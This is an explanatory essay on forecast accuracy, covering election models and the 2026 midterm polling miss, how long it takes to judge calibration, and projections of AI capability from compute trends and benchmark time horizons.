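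Wisconsin's forecast looked even stranger because it fell outside the range of its two inputs. The polls there put Trump ahead by 2.7 points and the fundamentals put Biden ahead by 0.2, but the combined forecast put Biden ahead by 1.3. Silver suspected a bug. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that the model was in effect blending the national vote separately from each state's position relative to it. Silver's figures fit that explanation. Relative to the nation, Wisconsin was 0.8 points more Republican in the polls and 3.1 points more Republican in the fundamentals. The combined forecast used 1.3, close to the polls, and subtracted it from a national Biden lead of 2.6, close to the fundamentals. Both of these numbers lie between their polling and fundamentals values, even though the resulting Wisconsin forecast does not.

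Gelman replied that Silver and 538 hardly differed on the fundamentals, since the gap between a Biden lead of 2.5 points and one of 3.3 is only 0.4 points of vote share. He thought they disagreed mainly about how far opinion could still move before November. Morris had estimated this from polls going back to 1948, including years with very large swings. Silver thought voters had become too partisan to move so much. He also pointed out that 538 had measured the swings in state polls, which are so sparse that some of the apparent movement was sampling error. Anyone who mistakes sampling error for real movement will put too little weight on early polls. Because of these different assumptions, 538 gave Biden a 14% chance of winning the popular vote by ten points or more, while Silver gave him 1.4%.

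Gelman's point explains the wide range of the 538 forecast better than its low weight on the polls. With about 110 days left and fundamentals accurate to 4 points of vote share, a 15% weight on the polls makes sense only if the typical swing before election day is about 9 points of vote share, or 19 points in the margin. A collapse like Dukakis's in 1988 would then be fairly ordinary. The correlations between states that 538 later blamed also moved the forecast towards the fundamentals, so Silver was right to suspect that a cautious view of drift was not the only cause.

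Biden withdrew from the race on 21 July, so neither forecast was tested. A single election result would have been weak evidence about either model anyway, and Silver had worried that people would treat it as proof that a model was sound.

### The broken leg problem

Silver thought that even his own 28% was too high. *The broken leg problem* (Silver, 2024) takes its name from an example in the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1957 discussion of when to overrule a formula. A model predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. The model has no data on broken legs, so anyone who knows about the injury should lower the forecast.

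A broken leg, in this sense, is a known fact that matters to the outcome but is missing from both the structural prior and the past data. For Silver, the fact was that Biden probably could not run a normal campaign. The fundamentals treated him as an ordinary incumbent. The polls reflected how voters reacted to the debate, and Biden's chances in Silver's forecast had fallen from 35% to 28%, but the model still assumed that he could recover as well as any other candidate who was behind. A regression could not correct for this because there have been too few elections. Silver later said that a thousand elections might show that candidates over 80 do three points worse than the fundamentals predict, but there have been far fewer than that.

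A forecaster who spots a broken leg usually knows which way to adjust the forecast but has to guess by how much, and experts don't guess this well. The 452 expert forecasts in *Predicting elections* were right 62% of the time about which way the polls would err, but the typical expert's forecast of the vote was still 7% less accurate than a simple average of that day's polls. Campaign events are also rarely as clear as Meehl's example. Many look important for a week, and a forecaster who adjusts for all of them is relying on judgment instead of the model.

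One alternative is to make the forecast less certain without changing its central estimate. Gelman recommended that if a party replaced its candidate, forecasters should keep the old polls, add an extra error term for the new candidate's unknown effect, and correct the fundamentals so that they no longer assumed an incumbent was on the ballot. Silver planned to switch his model off for about two weeks, until pollsters had asked about the replacement. Either way, the forecaster treats the old evidence as less informative and doesn't invent a number to replace it.

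### The 2026 midterms

In the 3 November 2026 congressional elections, the polls pointed to a Democratic win but understated its size. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, reported for Axios that Democrats were on course to win the national House vote by about 13 points, compared with 8.9 points in Silver's final polling average. The gap of roughly four points is similar to the 2020 miss, but in the opposite direction.

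*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, Pew Research Center, 6 November 2026) compared polling averages with early counts in 27 races for senator and governor. Democrats beat their polls by about four points on average, and by at least two points in 23 of the 27 races, according to a news summary, *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026). The differences ranged from under half a point to about nine. If the errors had been independent, they would have favoured each party in roughly half of the races. Keeter reached the same overall conclusions on 12 November with fuller counts.

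A few polling averages had the wrong candidate ahead. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) lists the races for governor of Texas and senator from South Carolina. Democrats won both after trailing in the polls.

Whether the polls did worse than in 2016 depends on the measure. Rothschild's comparison uses the national House vote. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) combines that vote with individual races for the House, the Senate and governor, and finds an average miss of 3.5 points. That is the fourth-largest miss since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016, and compares with a usual miss of 2.8 points. By the time Morris wrote, the expected Democratic lead in the national House vote had grown to about 14 points, which made the polls' miss on that vote about five points.

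Morris blames most of the miss on pollsters' models of who would vote. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result. His final poll put their lead at 12 points. Across the industry, he found that the largest errors were in polls that relied most on whether people had voted before. His evidence that pollsters reached the right people comes mainly from his own surveys, and he concedes that it would not reveal every kind of refusal.

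Another possible cause is a correction that pollsters adopted after underestimating Trump. Many now weight their samples so that respondents' reported votes in the last presidential election match the actual result. But some people who voted for Trump in 2024 no longer say so. Pollsters then find too few Trump voters and give extra weight to those who still report voting for him, who are more loyal. Nuttycombe and Foley estimated before the election, in *Total Recall Bias*, that this was taking one or two points away from Democrats in a typical poll. If they are right, the correction for one systematic error helped cause the next, and a forecaster who assumed a repeat of 2020 would have adjusted in the wrong direction.

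The fundamentals would not have corrected the forecast. On election day, Fisher (2026) noted in *US midterms 2026* that Democrats had won the House vote by 5.9 points in 2006 and 8.6 in 2018, both midterms under Republican presidents. A forecaster who gave more weight to those results would have predicted a smaller Democratic lead than the polls did, and missed by more. But two midterms are a crude guide, and a fitted model that included Trump's approval rating might have predicted a larger win.

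Forecasts of who would control Congress still turned out well. Two days after the vote, Morris (2026) compared the final probabilities in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. Morris now works at FiftyPlusOne, a forecasting site, so he was grading his own model against its rivals. Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money prediction markets.

| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
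|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (Morris) | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (Silver) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| *The Economist* | about 93% | about 50% |

Two other forecasters, VoteHub (89%) and Decision Desk HQ (84%), were less sure of the House. Democrats won both chambers, so ranking these forecasts by Brier score is the same as ranking them by the probability they gave Democrats. FiftyPlusOne comes first for the House and Silver first for the Senate. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a separate *New York Times* analysis, which found the markets no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign but better near the end, when the polling had become stale.

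Different assumptions about shared polling error would produce about the same spread as the House probabilities show. According to Fisher, FiftyPlusOne and an academic team both estimated that Democrats needed to win the national vote by about four points to take half the seats. The polls had them ahead by 8.9, which left room for an error of 4.9 points. If shared errors have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the chance of a majority is 98%. If the standard deviation is 4.9 points, it is 84%. This calculation leaves out the seat-by-seat data that the models use, but its results cover the whole range from FiftyPlusOne to Decision Desk HQ. The polls did miss by about four or five points, but by underestimating the Democrats, so the most confident forecaster got the best score.

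The Senate was closer, and the direction of the error mattered more. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) examined final polls from five organisations in the six races the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups. Every miss of more than five points understated the Democrat, and Democrats won all six races. If the races had been independent coin tosses, Democrats would win all six once in 64 elections, but one shared error can decide them all together. Democrats ended with 56 seats to 44, a gain of nine when they had needed four for a majority. If the polls had missed by the same amount in the other direction, Republicans would probably have kept the Senate, and a forecaster who gave even odds would have scored better than both Morris and Silver.

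## How well calibrated are election forecasts, and how long does it take to know?

Just before the 2026 midterms, *The Economist* gave Democrats about a 50% chance of winning the Senate and Nate Silver gave them 82%. Democrats won, so Silver's forecast scored better, but one result can't show that 82% was the right probability. That takes many elections, and presidential elections come only every four years. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long this would take.

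### How many presidential elections would it take?

Grimmer and colleagues first compared a forecaster with a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin. They assumed that elections are independent and that the forecaster has the same chance of being right each time. They calculated how many elections it takes for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, which was 538's record over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years. A forecaster with 85% accuracy needs 48 years, and one with 55% accuracy needs 2,236 years.

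Much of the wait is due to the pundit's lucky guesses. After one election, the 75% forecaster is ahead with a probability of only 37.5%, because half the time both are right or both are wrong. If the forecaster only had to call more than half of the winners, regardless of the pundit's record, nine elections, or 36 years, would be enough.

They next considered forecasters who give probabilities. Suppose the favourite in every election has a true 89% chance of winning, the final figure 538 gave Joe Biden in 2020. An "oracle" always says 89%, and a rival always gives a lower number. The oracle has the better Brier score whenever the favourites' actual win rate is above the midpoint of the two forecasts. If the rival says 50%, the midpoint is 69.5%, and the oracle needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of being ahead. If the rival says 85%, the midpoint is 87%, and the oracle needs 2,588 years to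 have the same chance, because a little bad luck can push the win rate below the midpoint.

That long a wait matters less than it seems, because a forecaster who says 85% when the true probability is 89% adds only 0.0016, the square of the gap, to their expected Brier score. But large disagreements can also take longer than a career to settle. In July 2024, 538 gave Biden a 53% chance of winning, while Silver gave him 28%. If the same disagreement came up in every election and 28% was always correct, Silver would need roughly 30 to 35 elections to have a 95% chance of the better score.

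Presidential forecasters also predict each state, so each election gives about 50 results to check. To find out how much this helps, Grimmer and colleagues assumed that 538's 2020 model was exactly right and drew a complete set of state results from it for each of 1,000 elections, or 4,000 years. They then compared that model's forecast with four others: 538's forecast from 2016, *The Economist*'s, the site The Cycle's, and prices on the prediction market PredictIt. The table shows how many years it takes for the 2020 model to be reliably ahead.

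| Rival forecast | Scored on state probabilities (Brier) | Scored on state winners | Scored on electoral votes (absolute error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 538 (2016) | 56 | 108 | 156 |
| The Cycle | 68 | 220 | 2,612 |
| *The Economist* | 84 | 1,268 | more than 4,000 |
| PredictIt | 88 | 92 | 176 |

State probabilities give the quickest answer, but someone who republished the 2016 forecast could still go undetected for half a century. The simulation repeats the conditions of 2020 in every election, whereas different methods may do best in different years, so Grimmer and colleagues expect real waits to be longer.

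### Why seats in one election are not independent tests

States add so little because a forecaster tends to be right or wrong in many of them together. If ρ is the correlation between being right in one state and being right in another in the same year, the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy over N states and T elections is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT} + \frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}$$

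where σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. Adding states shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. It follows that N states are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 50 states and the District of Columbia are worth fewer than five, and even a thousand counties would not be worth more.

Shared errors can also make good probabilities look bad. Suppose Democrats trail by two points in each of a hundred seats. The forecaster allows for a polling error shared by all the seats, with a standard deviation of four points, and a separate local error in each seat, with a standard deviation of three points, which gives each Democrat a 34% chance of winning. About 75 of them win in a year when the polls understate Democrats by four points everywhere, and about two win in a year when the polls overstate them by four points. The forecaster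 may have been right to say 34% in both years, but would look badly calibrated in either year alone.

On the morning of the 2026 election, G. Elliott Morris expected 54 Democratic senators if the polls missed as they had in 2018 and 2022, and 50 if they missed as they had in recent presidential years, according to Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026). An error shared across the polls could therefore shift his forecast by four seats. AI forecasts have a similar problem, because one unexpectedly strong model can settle a dozen benchmark questions at once.

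Daily forecasts of the same event are not independent tests either. Morris reports that his site, FiftyPlusOne, beat the prediction market Kalshi on all 95 days from the start of August, for both the House and the Senate. But its forecasts were consistently more favorable to Democrats, who won both chambers, so the 95 days amount to one test per chamber. Those two tests are also related, because the same national swing helped decide both.

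### Does scoring vote shares solve the problem?

Andrew Gelman agreed that there are too few elections but thought Grimmer and colleagues had overstated their case. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, he objected that the coin-toss comparison uses only the winner and ignores the margin. Ronald Reagan won by 18 points in 1984. If two forecasters named Reagan, one expecting a comfortable win and the other a near tie, the coin-toss test gives them the same credit, although both learned something from the margin.

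Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster with 85% accuracy who started in 1980 would only now be approaching the 48 years needed to beat the coin-tossing pundit. Gelman replied that this calculation still considered only who won each election. Fundamentals models had predicted the margins from 1984 to 1996 well enough to show that those elections were not coin tosses. Rajiv Sethi, an economist who studies prediction markets, suggested a different test, in which an imaginary trader bets according to each forecast. He suspected that a trader who treated every race as a coin toss would lose a lot of money.

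Gelman has the better argument about coin tosses. Most states are not close, so a forecaster who gives Republicans a 50% chance even in safe states like Wyoming will soon have a poor record. Morris, then at 538, proposed a harder standard, which is to compare forecasters with a pundit who expects each state to vote roughly as it did last time. A forecaster who does no better than that pundit has added little to public knowledge.

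Vote shares help less when both forecasters are competent. Suppose one forecaster's errors in the national vote have a standard deviation of 2 points and another's have 3, and neither forecaster favours a party. If their errors are independent, the better forecaster needs about 18 elections to have a 95% chance of a smaller average squared error. If they rely on the same polls and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, eight elections are enough, because most of the bad luck affects both equally. But if the standard deviations are 2 and 2.4 points, the better forecaster needs about 30 elections even with that correlation.

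Scoring vote shares therefore cuts some waits from centuries to decades, so a forecaster can reject a poor method within a working lifetime. It can't show which of two reasonable models is better. Gelman accepts that nobody can know whether the *Economist* model he works on is the best. He thinks the evidence can rule out only clearly bad forecasts, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016.

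### What the Senate record adds

Congressional elections provide more results. Chen and colleagues had 501 for their Senate model, which uses past elections to estimate how much weight to give the polls. To test it, they left out one election year at a time, fitted the model to the other years, and predicted the missing one. They measured coverage, the share of results that fell inside the model's 95% intervals.

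| Days before the vote | Typical error, full model | Coverage, full model | Coverage, polling stage alone | Coverage, Linzer's method adapted to the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 8.2 points | 92% | 80% | 55% |
| 28 | 6.8 points | 93% | 86% | 50% |
| 14 | 5.9 points | 94% | 82% | 51% |
| 7 | 5.6 points | 96% | 82% | 51% |
| 0 | 5.3 points | 95% | 75% | 53% |

The full model's typical error falls by about a third between eight weeks out and election day, but its coverage stays close to 95% because its earlier intervals are wider by nearly the right amount. Linzer's method has no term for shared polling error, and newer polls can't make up for that, so almost half of the results fall outside its intervals even on election day. The full model uses past elections to estimate the usual size of the gap between polls and results, including the shared part.

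If the 501 results at eight weeks were independent, the standard error of the coverage would be about one point, and 92% would be clear evidence of overconfidence. But each election year had only about 36 races, and results in the same year may fall outside their intervals together. If the correlation between these misses is 0.1, the 501 results are equivalent to about 110 independent ones. The standard error is then about two points, and the shortfall could be luck.

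Chen and colleagues had also chosen some of the model's settings using the same elections, so they tested it on newer ones. One week before the 2018 vote, every result was inside its 95% interval. For 2020 they made the forecast in advance, and only Maine's result fell outside its interval. Both results are encouraging, but they cover just two election years. Grimmer and colleagues also point out that a model that works well in one setting may not work in another, so a good Senate record doesn't guarantee a good presidential one.

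Another way to get more independent results is to include older elections. In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King describe a model of congressional races that uses every election result since 1946. They check its uncertainty by repeatedly forecasting one election ahead, as a forecaster would have done at the time, and judge its calibration on events pooled from many elections. If events it gave a 10% chance never happened, the model was underconfident, even if it picked every winner. The period since 1946 includes about 40 national House elections, so a lean in one year's polls can offset a lean in another's. The drawback is that many of those elections took place in a very different political system.

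### Seat forecasts in 2026

The 2026 midterms supplied hundreds of new results, and forecasters graded themselves within days. Morris ranked his own model, FiftyPlusOne, second on six measures of accuracy among eight forecasters and the prediction markets, behind Silver. A *New York Times* analysis found the markets better near the end of the campaign, but according to Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, it ranked his model first over the whole campaign.

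These rankings measure accuracy in one year, and Morris treats them too readily as proof of calibration. A forecaster can get a Brier score of zero only by giving every event a probability of 0% or 100% and always being right, so Morris is wrong to write that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score zero.

FiftyPlusOne's earlier forecasts of seats and votes were less accurate than its ranking suggests. On 3 August, its *Election forecast* (2026) predicted 230 Democratic House seats, with a range of 211 to 253, and a national vote lead of seven points, plus or minus five. Democrats won between 255 and 260 seats and led by about 14 points, both above the predicted ranges. The model was still more accurate than its rivals about who would win, because their forecasts were even less favorable to Democrats. The two misses don't prove that its ranges were too narrow, since a larger lead in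 votes also brings more seats.

Counting correct winners is even less informative, because most seats are safe. The small forecasting site Call the Map picked 442 of the first 473 winners correctly, or 93%. According to Call the Map's *Prediction game results*, 31 of the 54 people who entered its contest still outscored it.

### Accuracy as the vote approaches

The Senate model becomes more accurate near the election partly because it gives the polls more weight. Branstetter, Chian and colleagues (2024), in *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts*, examined a model that uses only polls of voting intention, so it can't shift weight away from the fundamentals. They borrowed its structure from models of infectious disease. Voters are Democratic, Republican or undecided, and support spreads by contact. For a single state with no outside influence, the Democratic share D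 changes according to

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\gamma D + \beta U D$$

Here U is the undecided share, γ is the rate at which Democrats become undecided, and β is the rate at which they win over undecided voters. A matching equation describes Republicans. The full model also lets voters in one state influence those in another. Branstetter and colleagues averaged each state's polls by month and chose the rates that best fitted those averages. They simulated the period from 1 January to election day 10,000 times with random disturbances.

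They repeated this for each month from July to November, covering presidential elections from 2004 to 2020 and races for senator and governor from 2012 to 2022. Accuracy tended to improve towards election day on all three measures: the share of winners called correctly, the error in swing-state margins, and the Brier score. This is consistent with drift being a large part of the early error.

But the year also mattered a great deal. About a month before the vote, the average error in swing-state margins was 2.2 points in 2004 and 2012, 4.3 in 2020, 5.4 in 2016 and 6.4 in 2008. The errors were smaller in the three years when an incumbent was running, but five elections are too few to establish a rule. A forecaster who had seen only 2004 and 2012 would have expected errors less than half as large as those in 2008 and 2016.

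Branstetter and colleagues also tried to remove systematic error by adjusting each pollster's results for its average past lean. This reduced the 2020 swing-state error by about 1.8 points on average, but it made little difference in the 2012 and 2016 presidential races and made the 2014 Senate forecasts almost two points worse. The adjustment helps only if the next election has the same kind of error as past ones.

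### Does combining forecasts help?

If forecasters can't tell which method is best, they can average several. *Predicting elections*, by Andreas Graefe, tests this directly on the four presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. He had 452 forecasts of the national vote from a panel made up mainly of American political scientists. He compared each one with that day's RealClearPolitics polling average, which doesn't correct for pollsters' leanings, and with the average of five fundamentals models. He chose models that use no polls about the candidates so that they would add separate information.

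The combined forecast in *Predicting elections* gives equal weight to the expert forecast, the polls and the fundamentals. Its average error was 1.2 points of vote share, 24% lower than the experts' 1.6 and 19% lower than the polls' 1.5. Averaging only the expert forecast and the polls reduced the polls' error by 5%. Most of the improvement over the polls therefore came from adding the fundamentals, even though they were the least accurate source, with an average error of 3.2 points.

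A poor forecast can improve an average if it errs in the opposite direction from the others. In 2016 the polls overstated the Democratic vote by 1.5 points and the typical expert overstated it by 1.7. Adding a fundamentals forecast that was 3.2 points too low would have made the average of the three exactly right. If that forecast had been 3.2 points too high, the average would have been off by 2.1 points, more than either the polls or the expert. Experts erred in the same direction as the polls in all four elections, which is why adding an expert to the polls helped so little.

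Equal weights were probably not the best weights. If the errors of the polls and fundamentals were independent, the formula based on their variances would put about 82% on the polls and 18% on the fundamentals, whereas Graefe's average put 33% on the fundamentals. But calculating the better weights requires knowing how large the errors are, and four elections give only a very rough estimate. Graefe also cites two studies in which the methods that had been more accurate in the past tended to be less accurate later. Equal weights avoid that problem because they don't depend on past performance.

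Grimmer and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2008 to 2020. The average of the fundamentals forecasts missed the two-party vote by 1.0 point, and individual poll-based forecasts missed it by 0.9. The poll-based forecasts were more accurate in the first two elections and the fundamentals in the last two. The comparison favors the fundamentals, because averaging at least ten forecasts for each year lets opposite errors cancel. The fundamentals error was also much lower than in Graefe's study, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of models and years.

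Graefe's 452 forecasts cover only four elections, so they have the same weakness as FiftyPlusOne's 95 days. Nearly three quarters of them come from 2012 and 2016, so those two years dominate the averages. The combined forecast beat both the polls and the typical expert in 2004 and 2016, when the fundamentals erred in the opposite direction from the polls and experts. In 2008 and 2012, all three erred in the same direction, and the combined forecast did not beat both the polls and the typical expert.

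## How much can compute trends say about future AI capability?

Training compute is the closest equivalent in AI forecasting to the economic fundamentals used in election forecasting. Election forecasters need a regression to predict votes from economic growth, and AI forecasters need a similar step to predict capability from compute. Some forecasters leave compute out and extend the trend in capability itself.

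### Compute, its link to capability, and the calendar

A compute trend tracks only computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Extending this trend assumes that companies will keep adding chips, chips will keep improving, and training runs will keep getting longer. Developers of closed models rarely publish their compute, so many recent figures are estimates.

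A compute-to-capability link is a formula, fitted to existing models, that estimates how much capability increases with compute. A forecaster who uses it assumes that the next tenfold increase in compute will add as much capability as the formula implies, even though no model of that size exists yet.

A calendar trend plots capability against time, as in Epoch AI's line for the ECI, which rises 14 points a year. Forecasters who extend the line assume that all the causes of progress together will keep producing the same yearly gain. They need no data on those causes, but they have no way to adjust the forecast when one changes.

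While compute grows at its usual rate, these approaches give similar answers. If its growth halved on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, the calendar trend would still give 14 ECI points a year. A forecaster who thinks progress is proportional to compute growth would expect seven. One who thinks better algorithms will also keep getting more capability from the same compute, equivalent to a further 3.5-fold increase in compute each year, would expect about ten. After three years, the forecasts would be 42, 21 and 30 points above today's level. It is hard to tell from past data which forecaster is right, because compute has grown and algorithms have improved steadily over the same years.

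### Predicting a score from a release date

Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Two methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general capability score and then use it to predict the benchmark score.

For the general score, they tried both the Chatbot Arena rating and the first principal component of a table of benchmark results. The first principal component is the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Earlier research had found that this component alone accounts for about 80% of the variation.

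The first stage fits a straight line to the frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model outscored:

$$z = cx + d$$

Here x is the release date (or the logarithm of training compute) and z is the general score. The second stage fits an S-shaped curve from the general score to the benchmark score y:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ez + f)}}$$

In the exponent, e is the fitted slope on z, and f is a fitted constant. The curve keeps the forecast between 0 and 100%, so a steady rise in general capability can produce benchmark progress that is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again near the top. The second stage uses every model, including weak ones, because the relationship between general capability and a benchmark score should be the same for all of them. This gives the forecaster far more data than the few frontier models would.

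To backtest the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points of benchmark score.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
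|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute on both two-stage routes because, at least for models that set records, it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. In a separate test on all 38 models, many of which were small and weak for their time, compute predicted scores better than release date did, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6.

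The backtest is weak evidence about long-range forecasts. Few models set records, and some of the test periods were only two months long. A method could do well over two months and still miss a change that takes a year to develop.

For their real forecasts, the researchers used the release date and the Chatbot Arena rating. This method was only the second most accurate, but they chose it because companies had stopped publishing training compute for most frontier models, while nearly all of those models had an Arena rating. They forecast scores on three tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. SWE-bench Verified uses problems from real software projects, Cybench uses cybersecurity exercises, and RE-Bench uses machine-learning research tasks, where a score of 1 matches a human expert.

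An agent's score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort people put into its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up of a command line, Python and a file editor. The best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a low-elicitation forecast from their own simple set-up and a high-elicitation forecast that included the best public results.

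| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Median date for a very high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are based on high elicitation. With the simple set-up, the date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified moves to January 2028, so the choice of set-up matters about as much as the statistical uncertainty.

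The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. It predicted a score of 87% for January 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, among the best scores published that year. The error of about six points was smaller than the method's typical backtest error, although the forecast looked ten months ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be an underestimate, because their method left out the rapid growth in the computation models use while answering.

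The low-elicitation forecasts are harder to judge. They were for new models in the same simple set-up, so we can't check them against a company's own score. The RE-Bench forecast relied on METR's scores, and Pimpale and colleagues did not know the details of METR's set-up. Few people had tried hard to raise scores on Cybench by early 2025, so even the high-elicitation forecast of 66% included little gain from better tools.

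### What happens if compute growth slows

METR found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew roughly 3.3-fold a year. Extrapolating by date alone assumes that this rate will continue indefinitely. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to the rate if companies could not keep increasing compute so quickly.

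Their model starts with effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. If researchers find a method that needs half as much computation for the same result, A doubles. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute through some function F:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

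λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate stays constant only if β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. Algorithms therefore end up improving at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute R, the growth rates g satisfy

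$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R$$

Here γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant if the rest of the model is right. Halving the growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, therefore also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

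Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed growth would then stay at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the computation a dollar buys would keep increasing as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows.

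A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives about seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The second delay is longer because models reach any given horizon at 50% reliability before they reach it at 80%, so more of the progress towards the 80% milestone happens after growth slows. For example, if growth halves at the start of 2028, progress that would have taken one year takes two. A milestone due one year after the slowdown then arrives one year late, and a milestone due five years after it arrives five years late.

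### How strong are the model's assumptions?

Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant γ on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The models within each family differ in size, and therefore in compute, but were trained with nearly the same methods. They estimated γ at about 0.454, which means ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. After they corrected for models that used compute inefficiently, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within the families.

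The largest models in the data were well below the frontier, but they still did slightly worse than a constant slope would predict. When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for this small bend by letting the benefit of extra compute shrink, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. The result depends on two model families, and the researchers estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks rather than measuring them.

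The assumption that compute is the only bottleneck in algorithmic research is more disputed. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without extra hardware. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which the number of researchers matters. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45%.

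That version counts only human researchers. If AI systems did enough research to triple the effective workforce every year, while compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the same formula would give a reduction of only about a quarter. Anyone who expects AI to automate most AI research should therefore expect a delay much shorter than seven years.

### Compute spending in 2026

Spending on compute kept rising in 2026. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was tripling each year. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*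 (2026).

Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so a company that triples its spending in a year could buy about 4.5 times the compute. The real increase is probably a little smaller, because the price of renting chips rose by around 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and it expected similar growth in 2026.

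These figures match the early part of the path that Whitfill and colleagues used, but they also fit a forecast of no slowdown, because the two forecasts don't diverge until about 2028. The spending totals also include inference (the computation for serving customers), which the model leaves out. If inference is taking a growing share of spending, research compute is growing more slowly than the totals suggest.

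OpenAI has changed its compute plans since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in a July presentation. A larger total doesn't rule out a slowdown, because the time horizon in the model depends on how fast compute grows. If OpenAI spends more in 2026 and 2027, compute could grow more slowly from that higher level afterwards.

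Another projection points towards slower growth. OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* puts OpenAI's expected spending on research compute at $121 billion in 2028. If research takes between half and all of the $50 billion for 2026, spending would need to grow only 1.6- to 2.2-fold a year to reach that level. With chips improving at their recent rate, research compute would grow about 2.3- to 3.3-fold a year, less than fourfold. But this projection is based on company finances from before the funding rounds of early 2026, so it may already be too low.

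Chip supply is another reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world total. For fourfold growth to continue, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

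The world supply may not keep tripling either. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between generations of chips.

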